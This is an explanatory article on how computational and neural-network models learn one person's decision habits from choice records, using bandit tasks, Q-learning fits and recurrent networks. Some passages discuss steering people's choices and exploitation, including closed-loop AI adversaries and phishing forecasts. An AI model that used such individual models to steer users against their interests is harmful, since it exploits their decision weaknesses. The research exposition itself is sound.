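# How well AI systems can learn and exploit models of one person's decisions

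## What it means to model and exploit one person's choices

A choice model is any model that gives the probability of each option a person might choose next. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long written such models as short sets of equations to study how people learn and decide. Researchers now also train neural networks and language models on large records of human decisions to predict choices. Outside the laboratory, someone who can predict what a person would choose under different conditions may be able to arrange those conditions so that the person makes a particular choice. How far AI systems can do this to one individual depends on how much a model can learn from the limited record of that person's choices, and on how much its predictions help in influencing them.

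### The two-armed bandit

Much of the evidence comes from a simple laboratory game in which a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines on a screen, trying to win as much as possible. Psychologists call the game a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine's nickname, "one-armed bandit". *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a version with 1,000 choices in which one machine pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. Each play brings a reward or nothing, and the participant has to learn the percentages from the payouts. Other versions add machines, vary the size of the rewards or let the odds drift during the session.

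*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares the dilemma in the game to ordering in a restaurant. The familiar dish is safe, but an untried one might be better, and finding out is worth more to a diner who is staying in town for months than to one who leaves tomorrow. In this literature, "to exploit" means to take the option that looks best so far instead of exploring. It does not mean taking advantage of a person.

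Bandit tasks are useful for predicting choices because the experimenter knows every outcome the participant has seen, and a single session can yield a long record. But pressing buttons for small rewards is very different from choosing a pension, and a habit that appears in one may be absent from the other.

### How to score a forecast

Wilson and Collins describe "win-stay, lose-shift", one of the simplest choice models, in which a player repeats a choice that won and switches after one that lost. Real players are less strict, so the model has an adjustable parameter, ε, which is the share of choices the player makes at random. With two options and an ε of 0.2, the player has a 90% chance of repeating a winning choice under the model: 80% from the rule, plus half of the random 20%. A pooled model uses the same parameters for everybody, such as a single ε, while an individual model has parameters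 or inputs specific to one person, such as a separate ε for each player.

To fit the model, a researcher finds the value of ε that makes the recorded choices most probable. A close fit proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorize the record. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a "model" with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person chose, which fits the record perfectly but can't predict new choices. Researchers therefore test predictions on held-out data, which are choices or people they keep out of training and use only for testing.

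Accuracy is the more familiar way to score those predictions. It is the percentage of held-out choices on which the person took the option that the model rated most likely. It ignores how confident the model was, and a 51% forecast counts the same as a 99% one. Most of the research therefore also reports the negative log-likelihood, which uses the probabilities themselves. For each choice, take the probability p that the model gave to the option the person actually chose. Then average the logarithms over all n choices and flip the sign:

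score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster would score zero. A model that treats every choice between two options as a coin flip gives each option a probability of 0.5, so it scores −ln 0.5, or about 0.693.

Raising e to the power of minus the score converts any other score back to a probability. A score of 0.50 gives e^−0.50, or about 0.61. Schütt, Rothkegel and colleagues (2016) explain in *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models* that this number is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what the person did (multiply the n probabilities together, then take the nth root). If a model gave 0.9 to one choice and 0.4 to the next, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.36, which is 0.6. The ordinary average is higher, at 0.65, because a low probability reduces it less.

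The 0.61 is easy to mistake for an accuracy of 61%. Take a player who picks the left machine on 80% of trials, with no pattern in when, and three models that each make the same forecast on every trial:

| Forecast for "left" | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Geometric-mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.93 | 0.39 |

All three models are right equally often. On the log score, the underconfident model barely beats a coin flip, and the overconfident one does worse than a coin flip because the score penalizes it heavily for each surprise. The middle model's probabilities match the player's true odds exactly, so over a long run no forecaster could beat its score of 0.50 on this player.

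Log-loss scores from different tasks can't be compared directly, because the score for blind guessing depends on the number of options. With four options it is ln 4, or 1.386, which is the baseline in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026). A score of 0.80 would be respectable there, but with two options it would be worse than blind guessing, which scores ln 2, or 0.693.

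The player in the table also illustrates choice noise, meaning variation in choices that no available model predicts. Luo and colleagues point out that researchers identify randomness as whatever a model leaves unexplained, so some of what looks random under a simple model may be a pattern that the model is too rigid to express. A mediocre score can therefore mean a weak model or an erratic person. Trying more flexible models can help distinguish the two, but if they predict no better, that doesn't prove there was no pattern to find.

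### New people and new choices

Researchers can hold out all the data from some people to test whether a model predicts the choices of people it wasn't trained on. Or they can hold out some of each person's choices to test whether it predicts new choices by people it already has data on.

The difference has caused trouble in medicine. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program has to diagnose the disease from walking speed. If the researchers hold out all of a person's recordings for testing, the program does about as well as chance, since speed does not separate the groups cleanly. If they hold out single recordings, the program appears perfect. It has nine other recordings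 of the healthy person who walks at 0.4 meters per second, so it matches the new recording to those and answers correctly without having learned anything about Parkinson's.

Success that comes from recognizing the person is misleading in a tool meant to diagnose new patients, but it is what a model meant to predict one person needs. Saeb and colleagues therefore recommend training and testing personal models on records from the same person at different times. In practice, that means training on the earlier records and predicting the later ones.

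To show that a model has learned an individual, a test must use new choices by people the model already has data on. If a model has no data on two people who face the same situation, it has to make the same forecast for both, however different they are. A high score on strangers therefore reflects what people have in common. *Centaur* (2024), which trained a language model on psychology experiments, mainly tested predictions about strangers. For comparison, it fitted older cognitive models with one joint set of parameters for everyone in the training data, then scored their predictions on held-out participants.

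The two tests are harder to tell apart when a model takes a person's past choices as input. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) kept some participants out of training, then gave the trained model each one's record from one task and had it predict the same participant's choices in another. Although the model was not trained on these people, it had evidence about them when it made its predictions. For judging whether a model can learn an individual, this study belongs with the tests on known people.

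Even then, a model can predict a known person's next choice well simply because that person behaves like everyone else. Comparing its predictions with and without that person's data shows whether this is the case. Asano and colleagues ran their model with the participant's own record, with no record, and with another participant's record. Removing the record shows whether it helped at all. Swapping it is a sharper test of whether the model uses information specific to the participant, because another participant's record still contains general information about how people behave in such tasks. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) uses a similar design for judgments of faces, predicting each participant's held-out answers from that participant's own profile, from other participants' profiles, and from the population as a whole. If a model predicts no better from a person's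 own data than from the population's, it has not learned anything useful about that person.

### Shared and idiosyncratic biases

Here, a bias is a departure from good decision-making, and a shared bias is one that most people show. For example, consumers tend to perceive $4.99 as much lower than $5.00, which Strulov-Shlain's *More than a Penny's Worth* calls left-digit bias. A shop can profit from this bias by ending its prices in 99, without knowing anything about the individual customer.

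Idiosyncratic biases differ from person to person, and they often appear in laboratory tasks with two options. *Idiosyncratic choice bias naturally emerges from intrinsic stochasticity in neuronal dynamics*, by Lebovich, Darshan and colleagues, defines them as a tendency to choose one alternative over others with no identified reason. For example, one shopper may head for the left-hand checkout even when its queue is plainly longer, while another may favor the right. These habits cancel out when averaged over a crowd, so finding either one requires a record of that shopper's choices.

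The two kinds overlap, since people can have the same bias to different degrees. Stango and Zinman's *We are all behavioral, more or less* measures 17 biases in a panel of US consumers and studies how they relate to one another within each person. Someone for whom the missing cent makes an enormous difference has a common bias, but its unusual strength is a fact about that person.

### Why prediction does not guarantee influence

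Claims about AI and human choice often conflate predicting people in general, predicting how one person differs from others, and changing what that person does.

A model can predict people well in general without capturing how they differ. If eight shoppers in ten buy the item at $4.99, a model that forecasts an 80% chance for every shopper will do well, but it can't identify the two who won't buy. Psychologists call a version of this problem the reliability paradox, in which a task that produces a robust effect in experiments can be poor at telling people apart. This happens because an effect is easiest to demonstrate when everyone shows it to about the same degree, which leaves little variation between people to measure. *Are we capturing individual differences?* examines this problem in tests of social abilities such as empathy and emotion recognition.

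Steering a person means arranging rewards, options or messages so that they choose what the steerer wants. This requires knowing how the person responds to the things the steerer controls, not just how they differ from other people. For example, a model could perfectly predict a bandit player who always picks the left machine, whatever it pays, but no arrangement of rewards would move that player to the right one. A record of ordinary choices may contain little information about how a person responds to such changes. A steerer may also create situations unlike any in the record, where the model's forecasts are untested.

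Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, propose steering people's choices as a test of choice models in its own right, partly because researchers usually check a model's fit under a narrow range of conditions. They set up a competition using a game with two options and 100 trials. Entrants must assign a reward to exactly 25 trials of each option, and they try to place those rewards so that players choose one designated option as often as possible. Choice architecture means placing them by a rule of thumb, such as putting the designated option's rewards early to make a good first impression, while choice engineering means using a quantitative model to search for the best placement. The outcome is the target share, the percentage of choices that go to the designated option. Dan and Loewenstein call this "bias", but it is different from the biases described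 above.

Some entrants fix the whole schedule in advance (open-loop steering), while others write a program that reacts to each player's choices (closed-loop steering). An adversary is an AI agent trained to steer a person or a model of a person. Researchers first trained one on human choice data in work published in 2020.

A system can also steer people's choices without modeling any individual. Prices ending in 99 cents do this, as does a schedule that is identical for every player. An experiment showing that an AI system changed people's choices therefore does not by itself show that the system learned anything about those particular people.

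### Exploitation and help

Exploitation is steering a person's choices to benefit the steerer at that person's expense. This definition is narrower than the philosophical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* entry starts from the idea of taking unfair advantage of somebody and lists open disputes about what makes it unfair and whether the exploiter's motives matter. Asking who gains and who loses avoids most of these disputes, but the loss can still be hard to measure. In a bandit game, the experimenter can count the rewards a player missed. When an assistant talks a user into a more expensive phone contract, the loss depends on what the user needed and would otherwise have chosen.

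The definition also doesn't require secrecy, since a person can see exactly what a salesman is doing and still end up worse off. The paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. Much exploitation will fit that description, but not all of it.

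By this standard, many steering experiments involve no exploitation. In Dan and Loewenstein's game, each option carries 25 rewards, so a player who always takes the designated option earns the same as one who always takes the other. Such experiments measure the ability to steer choices, which somebody could use for exploitation.

The same capacity can serve the person. Dan and Loewenstein give the example of a teacher who knows which guest lecturers are the most interesting and wants to spread them over the year so that students keep coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, because patients may then be more likely to accept the operation that the surgeon thinks best for them. This may or may not be manipulative, but it is not exploitation if the surgeon is right about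 the operation and has nothing to gain from it. Models of individuals increase the potential for both exploitation and help. A forecast that a particular shopper is about to overspend is equally valuable to a seller and to a budgeting assistant that the shopper has asked to step in.

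## Fitting a reward-learning model to one person

A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift reacts only to the last outcome. Real players also take earlier payouts into account, and they differ in how quickly a new result outweighs the old ones. A reward-learning model describes this with a few parameters borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. The simplest version uses two parameters for each person.

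### The two equations

The model has a value, Q, for each option, which represents the reward the player expects from it. After each choice, the value of the chosen option changes:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old Q. The reward, r, is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The prediction error, r − Q, is how far the outcome was from what the player expected. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the prediction error added to Q. With α = 0 the player never learns, and with α = 1 the value of an option is its last outcome.

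A second equation, called softmax, turns the values into choice probabilities. If L and R are the current values of the left and right options, then:

P(left) = e^(βL) / (e^(βL) + e^(βR))

The parameter β, or inverse temperature, sets how consistently the player picks the option with the higher value. At β = 0 the player is equally likely to pick either option, and at a very high β the player nearly always picks the higher-valued one, even when the values are close. A low β can reflect either exploration or mistakes, which this equation can't distinguish. Psychologists call the first equation the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and researchers often call the whole model Q-learning.

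Two hypothetical players each have β = 5 and start with both values at 0. One learns slowly (α = 0.3) and the other quickly (α = 0.8). Each chooses left and wins, then chooses left again and gets nothing.

| | Slow learner: value of left | Slow learner: chance of left next | Fast learner: value of left | Fast learner: chance of left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
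| After the win | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| After the win and the loss | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The fast learner is more confident after the win but drops below the slow learner after a single loss.

Suppose a researcher sees only the choices and has to work out which player made them. A switch to the right straight after the win has a probability of 0.18 for the slow learner and 0.02 for the fast one, so it favors the slow learner by about ten to one. A stay favors the fast learner, but only by 0.98 to 0.82, or 1.2 to one. If the researcher could restart the game many times, it would take about thirteen stays at this point to cancel out one switch. Even the slow learner switches here less than one time in five, so most choices in a record provide little information about α.

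A switch after a win could also come from a player with a low β. After one win the value of the left option equals α, so the chance of staying depends only on α multiplied by β. A player with α = 0.75 and β = 2 has the same 0.82 chance of staying as the slow learner. A subsequent loss distinguishes the two players, because this player's chance of choosing left falls to 0.59 and the slow learner's to 0.74. Without such contrasts, a fit may not separate the two parameters. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* used a task whose outcomes involved no chance, and the two parameters traded off so strongly that the researchers gave every participant the same learning rate, 0.06.

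### From choices to parameters

The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which also sets ε in win-stay, lose-shift. A program runs the person's record through the two equations with different pairs of α and β to find the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood.

If the player above chooses the right-hand option after the win and the loss, the probability of all three choices is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.26, or 0.11, under the slow learner's parameters and 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.31, or 0.15, under the fast learner's. The fast learner fits better, but the difference is too small to conclude anything from three choices.

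The search can also stop at a pair that fits better than nearby pairs but isn't the best overall. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) guarded against this in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* by running each fit 20 times per participant from random starting points.

Two parameters can describe only two differences between people. Neither α nor β captures a player's tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of reward. Wilson and Collins model this tendency with a "choice kernel", a second running value for each option that rises when the player picks it and fades when the player doesn't, whatever the reward. The kernel has its own learning rate and inverse temperature, which brings the total to four parameters. Schaaf and colleagues instead use separate learning rates for gains and losses, because some people react more strongly to good outcomes than to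 bad ones. Each addition lets the model describe more kinds of people, but more parameters must then be estimated from the same choices.

Maximum likelihood fits each person separately, so a short record can produce an extreme estimate by chance. Hierarchical fitting estimates each person's parameters together with their spread across a group, and it pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. It is a compromise between fitting one model to everyone and fitting a separate model to each person.

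Suppose learning rates in a group average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate from one player's choices alone is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.2. In a simplified calculation, weighting the two figures by their precision pulls the player's estimate down to 0.48, much closer to the group average than to 0.8. If a longer record of choices cuts the standard error to 0.05, the weighted estimate rises to 0.72.

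This usually reduces the error across the group, but it makes people who really are unusual look more ordinary than they are until they have supplied enough choices. That's a serious drawback for anyone trying to find idiosyncratic biases, though the alternative is to mistake noise for individual differences.

### Checking the fit on simulated people

Researchers can't observe a real person's true learning rate, so they test their fitting methods on simulated people. In this test, called parameter recovery, they choose an α and a β, use the model to simulate choices in the game, fit the model to those choices, and compare the fitted values with the ones they chose. They usually measure recovery by the correlation between true and fitted values across many simulated people. A constant error doesn't lower this correlation (estimates that are all 0.2 too high still correlate perfectly), so Wilson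 and Collins recommend plotting the values as well.

Wilson and Collins ran this check on their two-armed bandit with 1,000 choices. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values overall, and those of β were most accurate when β was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of α also got worse. When β is near zero, choices are almost random and reveal little about what the player has learned. When β is very high, the player takes the better-looking option almost every time, so raising β further barely changes the choices.

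A thousand choices is far more than most experiments collect. Schaaf and colleagues simulated 100 people making 160 choices across eight pairs of pictures, each of which they had to learn from scratch. With maximum likelihood, the correlation between true and fitted values was 0.61 for β, 0.48 for the learning rate for gains and 0.79 for the learning rate for losses. Hierarchical fitting raised these to 0.84, 0.63 and 0.87. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two sets of numbers have in common, so even hierarchical fitting captured only about 40% of the variation in the learning rate for gains.

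How many choices a fit needs depends heavily on the parameter. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* ran the check at four lengths on a more complicated game. In one version of this game, the player picks a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet, then picks an alien there who may hand over a reward. The planning weight measures how far the player uses knowledge of which ship goes where, as opposed to just repeating first choices that paid off. The correlations below come from fits to the choices alone:

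| Parameter | 200 choices | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, second stage | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Learning rate, first stage | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Planning weight | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Many studies use the game to measure the planning weight, but the researchers needed about 1,000 choices to estimate it at a level they considered acceptable. When they also modeled how long each decision took, 200 choices were enough for a correlation of 0.90. Reaction times help because a slower choice suggests that the options seemed closer in value.

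Other tasks need less data. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* compared versions of a task with 80 and 180 short bandit games, each with four forced choices followed by one or six free ones. Correlations for individual parameters ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 with 80 games and from 0.88 to 0.94 with 180.

Studies that compare groups can make up for short records by recruiting more people. *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* (Schreiber, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which two groups of 20 people playing 200 games each were about as likely to reveal a given difference in exploration as two groups of 30 playing 130 games each. More participants make the group average more precise, but they improve the estimate for any one person only indirectly, because hierarchical fitting pulls each person's estimate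 toward that average.

All these figures are best cases, because the simulated people follow the model exactly and never get bored or change strategy. Real participants' parameters may also change over time. Schaaf and colleagues found that fitted learning rates were poorly reproducible after five weeks.

### Choosing more informative questions

Much of a typical record is uninformative, like the thirteen stays that balance one switch. A researcher who controls what the person sees can collect fewer uninformative choices through adaptive questioning, which means choosing each question based on the answers so far.

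*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) applied this to choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The model has a discount rate, k, that describes how fast a reward loses value with delay, and a β like the one above. A reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today. For someone with k = 0.01, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 now. Asking that person to choose between $1 now and $100 tomorrow would provide little information, because almost everybody waits. Offering $50 now or $100 in 100 days separates people with a k above 0.01 from those below it, and the next question can then split the remaining range. After every answer, the algorithm updates the probabilities of the candidate values of k and β and picks the question it calculates will reduce the uncertainty most.

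Ahn and colleagues compared this adaptive method with a staircase method, which raises or lowers the immediate reward by a simple rule. They counted the questions each method needed before two sessions in the same visit agreed with a reliability of 0.9. For 58 college students, the adaptive method needed seven questions on the first visit and six on the second. The staircase method had not reached 0.9 after all 42 questions on the first visit, and needed 39 on the second. For 35 patients with substance use disorders, the adaptive method needed 11 questions and the staircase method needed 27. The adaptive method also needed 11 for 808 online workers, who did not try the staircase method.

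These numbers are impressively small, but agreement between sessions shows only that a measurement is repeatable. The equation behind it could still be wrong. The task is also an easy case because it has one main parameter and each answer can be interpreted on its own. In a bandit game, the meaning of a choice depends on everything the player has won and lost so far.

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* describes a way to choose the machines' payout odds in bandit games in advance. The researchers simulated players to find the odds whose results would be most informative, then tested those odds on 326 people, who each played five blocks of 30 choices among three machines. They used the first two blocks to decide which of three choice models best described the participant. For the other three, they used odds tailored to measuring that model's parameters. The resulting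 data left less uncertainty about each person's parameters than data from participants who played with randomly drawn odds, and made the parameters easier to tell apart.

The best odds were surprisingly extreme, with many machines that always or never paid. If two machines always pay, a player who moves between them can't be reacting to a loss, so the move reveals a taste for variety. But in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, α and β were inseparable because the task's outcomes involved no chance. A question that is informative for one model can be useless for another, so adaptive questioning depends on having roughly the right model from the start.

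The odds may also have changed how people played. A model in which players mostly choose the machine that looks best, but tend to repeat or avoid their last choice, was the best fit for 45% of participants under the optimized odds and 14% under the random ones. The researchers suggest that people may adopt different strategies in more predictable environments. They also warn that participants may notice when a task adapts during play and behave differently.

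### Parameters that change during a session

The models so far have given each person one fixed α and β, but a player may grow tired, lose interest or settle on a favorite halfway through. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* (Ger, Nachmani and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method for tracking such changes from one choice to the next. It uses a recurrent network, a neural network that processes a person's choices and outcomes in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

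They trained it entirely on simulated players, 2,000 Q-learners who each made 1,000 choices and whose parameters occasionally jumped to new values. Because the researchers knew the true parameters at every moment, they could train the network to estimate them as well as to predict the next choice. They then froze the network and tested it on 30 new simulated players. It predicted their choices better than a maximum-likelihood fit with fixed parameters, and it estimated β more accurately. With fewer than 50 choices, it estimated parameters more accurately than maximum likelihood even for players whose parameters never changed.

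The first human test used records from 101 people, about a third of them with bipolar disorder, a third with depression and a third with neither. For this test the model had a third parameter, the tendency to repeat the last choice. The network again predicted choices better than fixed parameters did, though a recurrent network trained directly on human choices did better still. Nearly all of the first network's advantage over fixed parameters came from the two patient groups, and the difference for healthy participants was not statistically significant. Ger and colleagues highlighted two patients who switched from repeating the same choice to alternating on every turn. The network's estimate of their tendency to repeat changed when their behavior did, which a fixed parameter could not do. The network also beat fixed parameters in a second dataset, in which 44 people played games of only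 ten choices.

Once trained, such a network needs no new fitting for each person and can update its estimates after every choice. Ger and colleagues suggest using this to tailor interventions to a person's current state, and the same speed would suit closed-loop steering. But the accuracy of the estimates is limited by the equations used to simulate the players in the training data. Someone who deliberately alternates between options is following a plan that Q-learning doesn't include, so the network can only represent it as a change in Q-learning's parameters.

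### Letting an algorithm find the equation

Researchers wrote the learning rule above by hand. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to search for a better one. Participants inspected 100 phones from an imaginary factory, one at a time, and after each one reported the probability that the next phone would work. The true share of working phones drifted during the session. Because participants reported their expectations, the researchers could observe Q directly instead of inferring it from choices.

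The algorithm, called SINDy, received a list of possible ingredients, such as Q, r, Q², the trial number and various products of these. It then looked for a short combination that accounted for how the reports changed. The hand-written rule was among the possible answers. In both studies, with 455 and 177 participants, it found a different one:

change in Q = a·r − b·Q²

(The paper writes the left-hand side as the next value of Q, but its analysis only works if the equation gives the change in Q.) In the first study, a was 0.11 and b was 0.24, and the equation accounted for 20% of the variance in the reports, compared with 14% for the standard rule. In the second study, the figures were 20% and 17%.

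Under the standard rule, expectations end up centered on the true rate, but the new rule keeps them closer to the middle of the range. With the first study's numbers, a person watching a factory where 10% of phones work would come to expect roughly 21% to work, and at a true rate of 90% they would expect only about 64%. Even if every phone worked, their expectation would level off at √(a/b), or 68%. LaFollette and colleagues found that people above this level tended to lower their estimate even after seeing a working phone, which the standard rule can't produce. Noisy reports could explain some of that, since an unusually high answer is likely to be followed by a lower one.

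If the equation is right, it describes a shared bias whose strength differs between people. When the researchers fitted a and b to each participant in the first study, a averaged 0.21 (SD 0.18) and b averaged 0.45 (SD 0.46). Some of this spread must be estimation error. The shape of the rule also seemed to vary between people. The new equation was the best of five candidates for about two thirds of participants, and letting the exponent differ from 2 improved the fit for 61% of people in the first study and 78% in the second.

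LaFollette and colleagues then put their rule into the models from nine published datasets, mostly from bandit and two-stage games, and it improved the fit in eight. They measured fit with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters but scores a model on the same choices used to fit it. This is weaker evidence than a test on held-out data.

The new rule also changed a conclusion about one of those datasets, from a two-stage game with 100 players. The original analysis had found that the players planned ahead equally often whether the stakes were high or low. With the new learning rule in the model, the same choices implied that they planned less when the stakes were high. Conclusions about how a person decides can therefore depend on which learning equation the researcher assumed.

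## Recurrent neural networks that predict the next choice

Researchers can train a neural network to find patterns in choices without assuming a learning equation. They usually use a recurrent network, which Ger and colleagues trained on simulated Q-learners to track changing parameters. A recurrent network trained directly on human choices predicts what the person will do next without estimating α or β.

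### From one choice to the next

Before each choice, the network receives the person's last choice, the reward that followed, and any other relevant cue, such as the planet where the spaceship landed. It combines these with its hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous choice, to produce a new hidden state. A final layer turns the new hidden state into a score for each option, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

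Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, use a common design called a gated recurrent unit. When the hidden state is a single number, h, the update is:

h ← zh + (1 − z)n

The candidate, n, is a proposed new value between −1 and 1. The gate, z, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the old value that the network keeps. If h is 0.2, n is 0.9 and z is 0.7, the new value is 0.14 + 0.27, or 0.41. Rearranging the equation shows how close it is to Q-learning:

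h ← h + (1 − z)(n − h)

Here 1 − z acts as the learning rate, and n replaces the reward. Q-learning keeps its learning rate fixed, whereas z and n both depend on the last choice, the last reward and h itself. The network can therefore change h a lot after a surprising win and only a little after a routine one, or treat a win on the left differently from a win on the right. Larger networks have more of these hidden numbers, called units, and each unit can affect how the others change.

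The exact form of these responses depends on the network's parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, just as a maximum-likelihood fit adjusts α and β. But even a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, whereas the cognitive models that Ji-An and colleagues used for comparison have two to ten. To prevent the network from memorizing the record, researchers usually stop training when its predictions on a separate set of choices stop improving. They then freeze the weights, but the hidden state still changes after every choice.

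### How a network becomes personal

A network with one set of weights for everybody can still adapt to the person it is predicting, because its hidden state depends on what that person has done so far. Suppose half the players in a bandit game are the slow learner from the earlier example and half are the fast one. After a first win, the slow learner repeats the choice with probability 0.82 and the fast learner with probability 0.98, so the best forecast for an unknown player is 0.90. A player who switches instead is probably the slow learner. If the game restarts and that player wins on the first try again, the best forecast is 0.83.

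A recurrent network can learn to make this correction if its hidden state persists across the restart and its training data include both kinds of player. Q-learning with a single pooled α can't, because it makes the same forecast for any two players with the same option values. Katahira (2025), in *Excessive Flexibility?*, calls the network's ability to adjust in-context adaptation. This ability makes the distinction between pooled and individual models less clear.

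The other approach is to add something specific to the person. The network can convert each participant's identity code into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which it receives as input along with every choice and reward. Training adjusts the embedding to suit that participant. Alternatively, a researcher can give each person a separate network.

A recurrent network can adapt in context to people who weren't in its training data, but it has to learn about them again whenever its hidden state resets. An identity code is useful from the first choice of a session, but only for people in the training data. It can also capture habits too rare for the network to detect from a few recent choices.

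The same idea works with other types of network. Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, predicted whether people would judge an email to be phishing. They used data from 297 participants who each assessed 60 emails, and gave their models each person's earlier emails, answers and results. A language model trained further on these records imitated individuals better than the other models, including an older cognitive model based on memory for similar cases. The researchers want to use such models to train people to spot phishing, but the same forecasts would also be useful to scammers.

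### The first comparisons with reward-learning models

Much of this work goes back to Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), *Models that learn how humans learn*. They recruited 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy people of similar age, education and IQ. Each participant pressed a left or right button about 1,300 times over 12 blocks of 40 seconds to win chocolates or crackers. The better button produced a win between 8% and 25% of the time, depending on the block, and the other did so 5% of the time.

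The researchers trained a separate recurrent network, of a type called long short-term memory, for each of the three groups. They left out one person at a time, trained on the rest of the group, and predicted the missing person's choices. The scores therefore measure predictions for people outside the training data, although these predictions had the advantage of a network trained on people with the same diagnosis.

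The four baselines were ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, a more flexible Q-learning model, and a logistic regression that used the previous 18 choices and rewards. The flexible model kept several values for each button, each with its own learning rate, and several running records of past presses. The regression scored best in every group, though its lead over the flexible model was not statistically significant. The table gives the network's improvement over the regression, so the network's improvement over the Q-learning models was larger.

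| Group | Reduction in negative log-likelihood | Increase in geometric-mean probability | Runs of a single press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.069 | 7% | 17% |
| Depression | 0.107 | 11% | 37% |
| Bipolar | 0.128 | 14% | 45% |

The last column helps explain why the gain was larger for patients. A run is a series of presses on one button before a switch, and patients often made very short runs. Many patients, especially in the bipolar group, also alternated in a regular rhythm, with each run about as long as the one before. The recurrent network reproduced this rhythm. The regression and the flexible Q-learning model could partly reproduce alternation on every press, but not the longer rhythms.

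Healthy participants and those with depression were more likely to switch buttons straight after a win than after a loss. Ordinary Q-learning cannot produce this pattern, whatever α and β are, because a win raises the value of the chosen button.

Dezfouli and colleagues chose each network's size and training length using the same people they tested it on, which tends to inflate the scores, but they got similar results when they made these choices using the other two groups.

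They also used the three networks to guess each person's diagnosis, by checking which group's network predicted that person best. This was right 52% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. The flexible Q-learning model was right 50% of the time and the regression 46%, although both were worse at predicting choices. Predicting choices clearly better therefore helped very little in telling people apart, at least by diagnosis. Diagnosis is a crude label, since people with the same one can differ greatly.

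### A small network for each person

Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to individuals' choices and kept the networks small enough to interpret. They measured a model's size by how many of its variables change from one choice to the next. Q-learning with two independent option values has two, as does a two-unit network. Models of equal size therefore have equally large memories, but the network still has many more fixed parameters.

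Researchers first tested the networks on monkeys, rats and mice, most of which had made thousands of recorded choices. Networks with one to four units predicted an animal's held-out choices better than the cognitive models did, and larger networks did no better. But a network trained on one animal alone needed between 500 and 3,000 choices to predict better than the cognitive models, and few experiments on people collect that many.

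Their solution was knowledge distillation, in which a large network trained on many individuals teaches a small network for each one:

1. The teacher, a network with 20 units, trains on everybody's choices and receives an identity code for each individual.
2. The teacher goes through one individual's record and produces a probability for each option at every choice.
3. The student, a much smaller network, trains on the same record to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the actual choices.

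The probabilities help because a single recorded choice contains little information. If someone has a 70% chance of going left in some situation, each record shows only "left" or "right". It would take about 20 choices in that situation to estimate the 70% with a standard error of ten percentage points, while the teacher supplies its estimate every time. But the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher has learned little about a person beyond what is typical, the student will be a compact model of a typical person.

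Ji-An and colleagues measured how much less data a student network needed for one representative mouse, using a quarter of its choices as the test set. The student, which also learned from 16 other mice, needed only 350 of this mouse's choices to beat the best reward-learning model, while a network trained on this mouse alone needed 3,000. The comparison covers only one mouse, but it suggests that most of what the second network learned from its extra choices was common to mice in general.

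They then applied the method to three existing sets of human data:

| Task | People | Rounds per person | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, with the best one changing suddenly | 1,010 | 160 | 120 / 20 / 20 |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 | 150 | 110 / 20 / 20 |
| Two-stage game | 1,961 | 200 | 150 / 25 / 25 |

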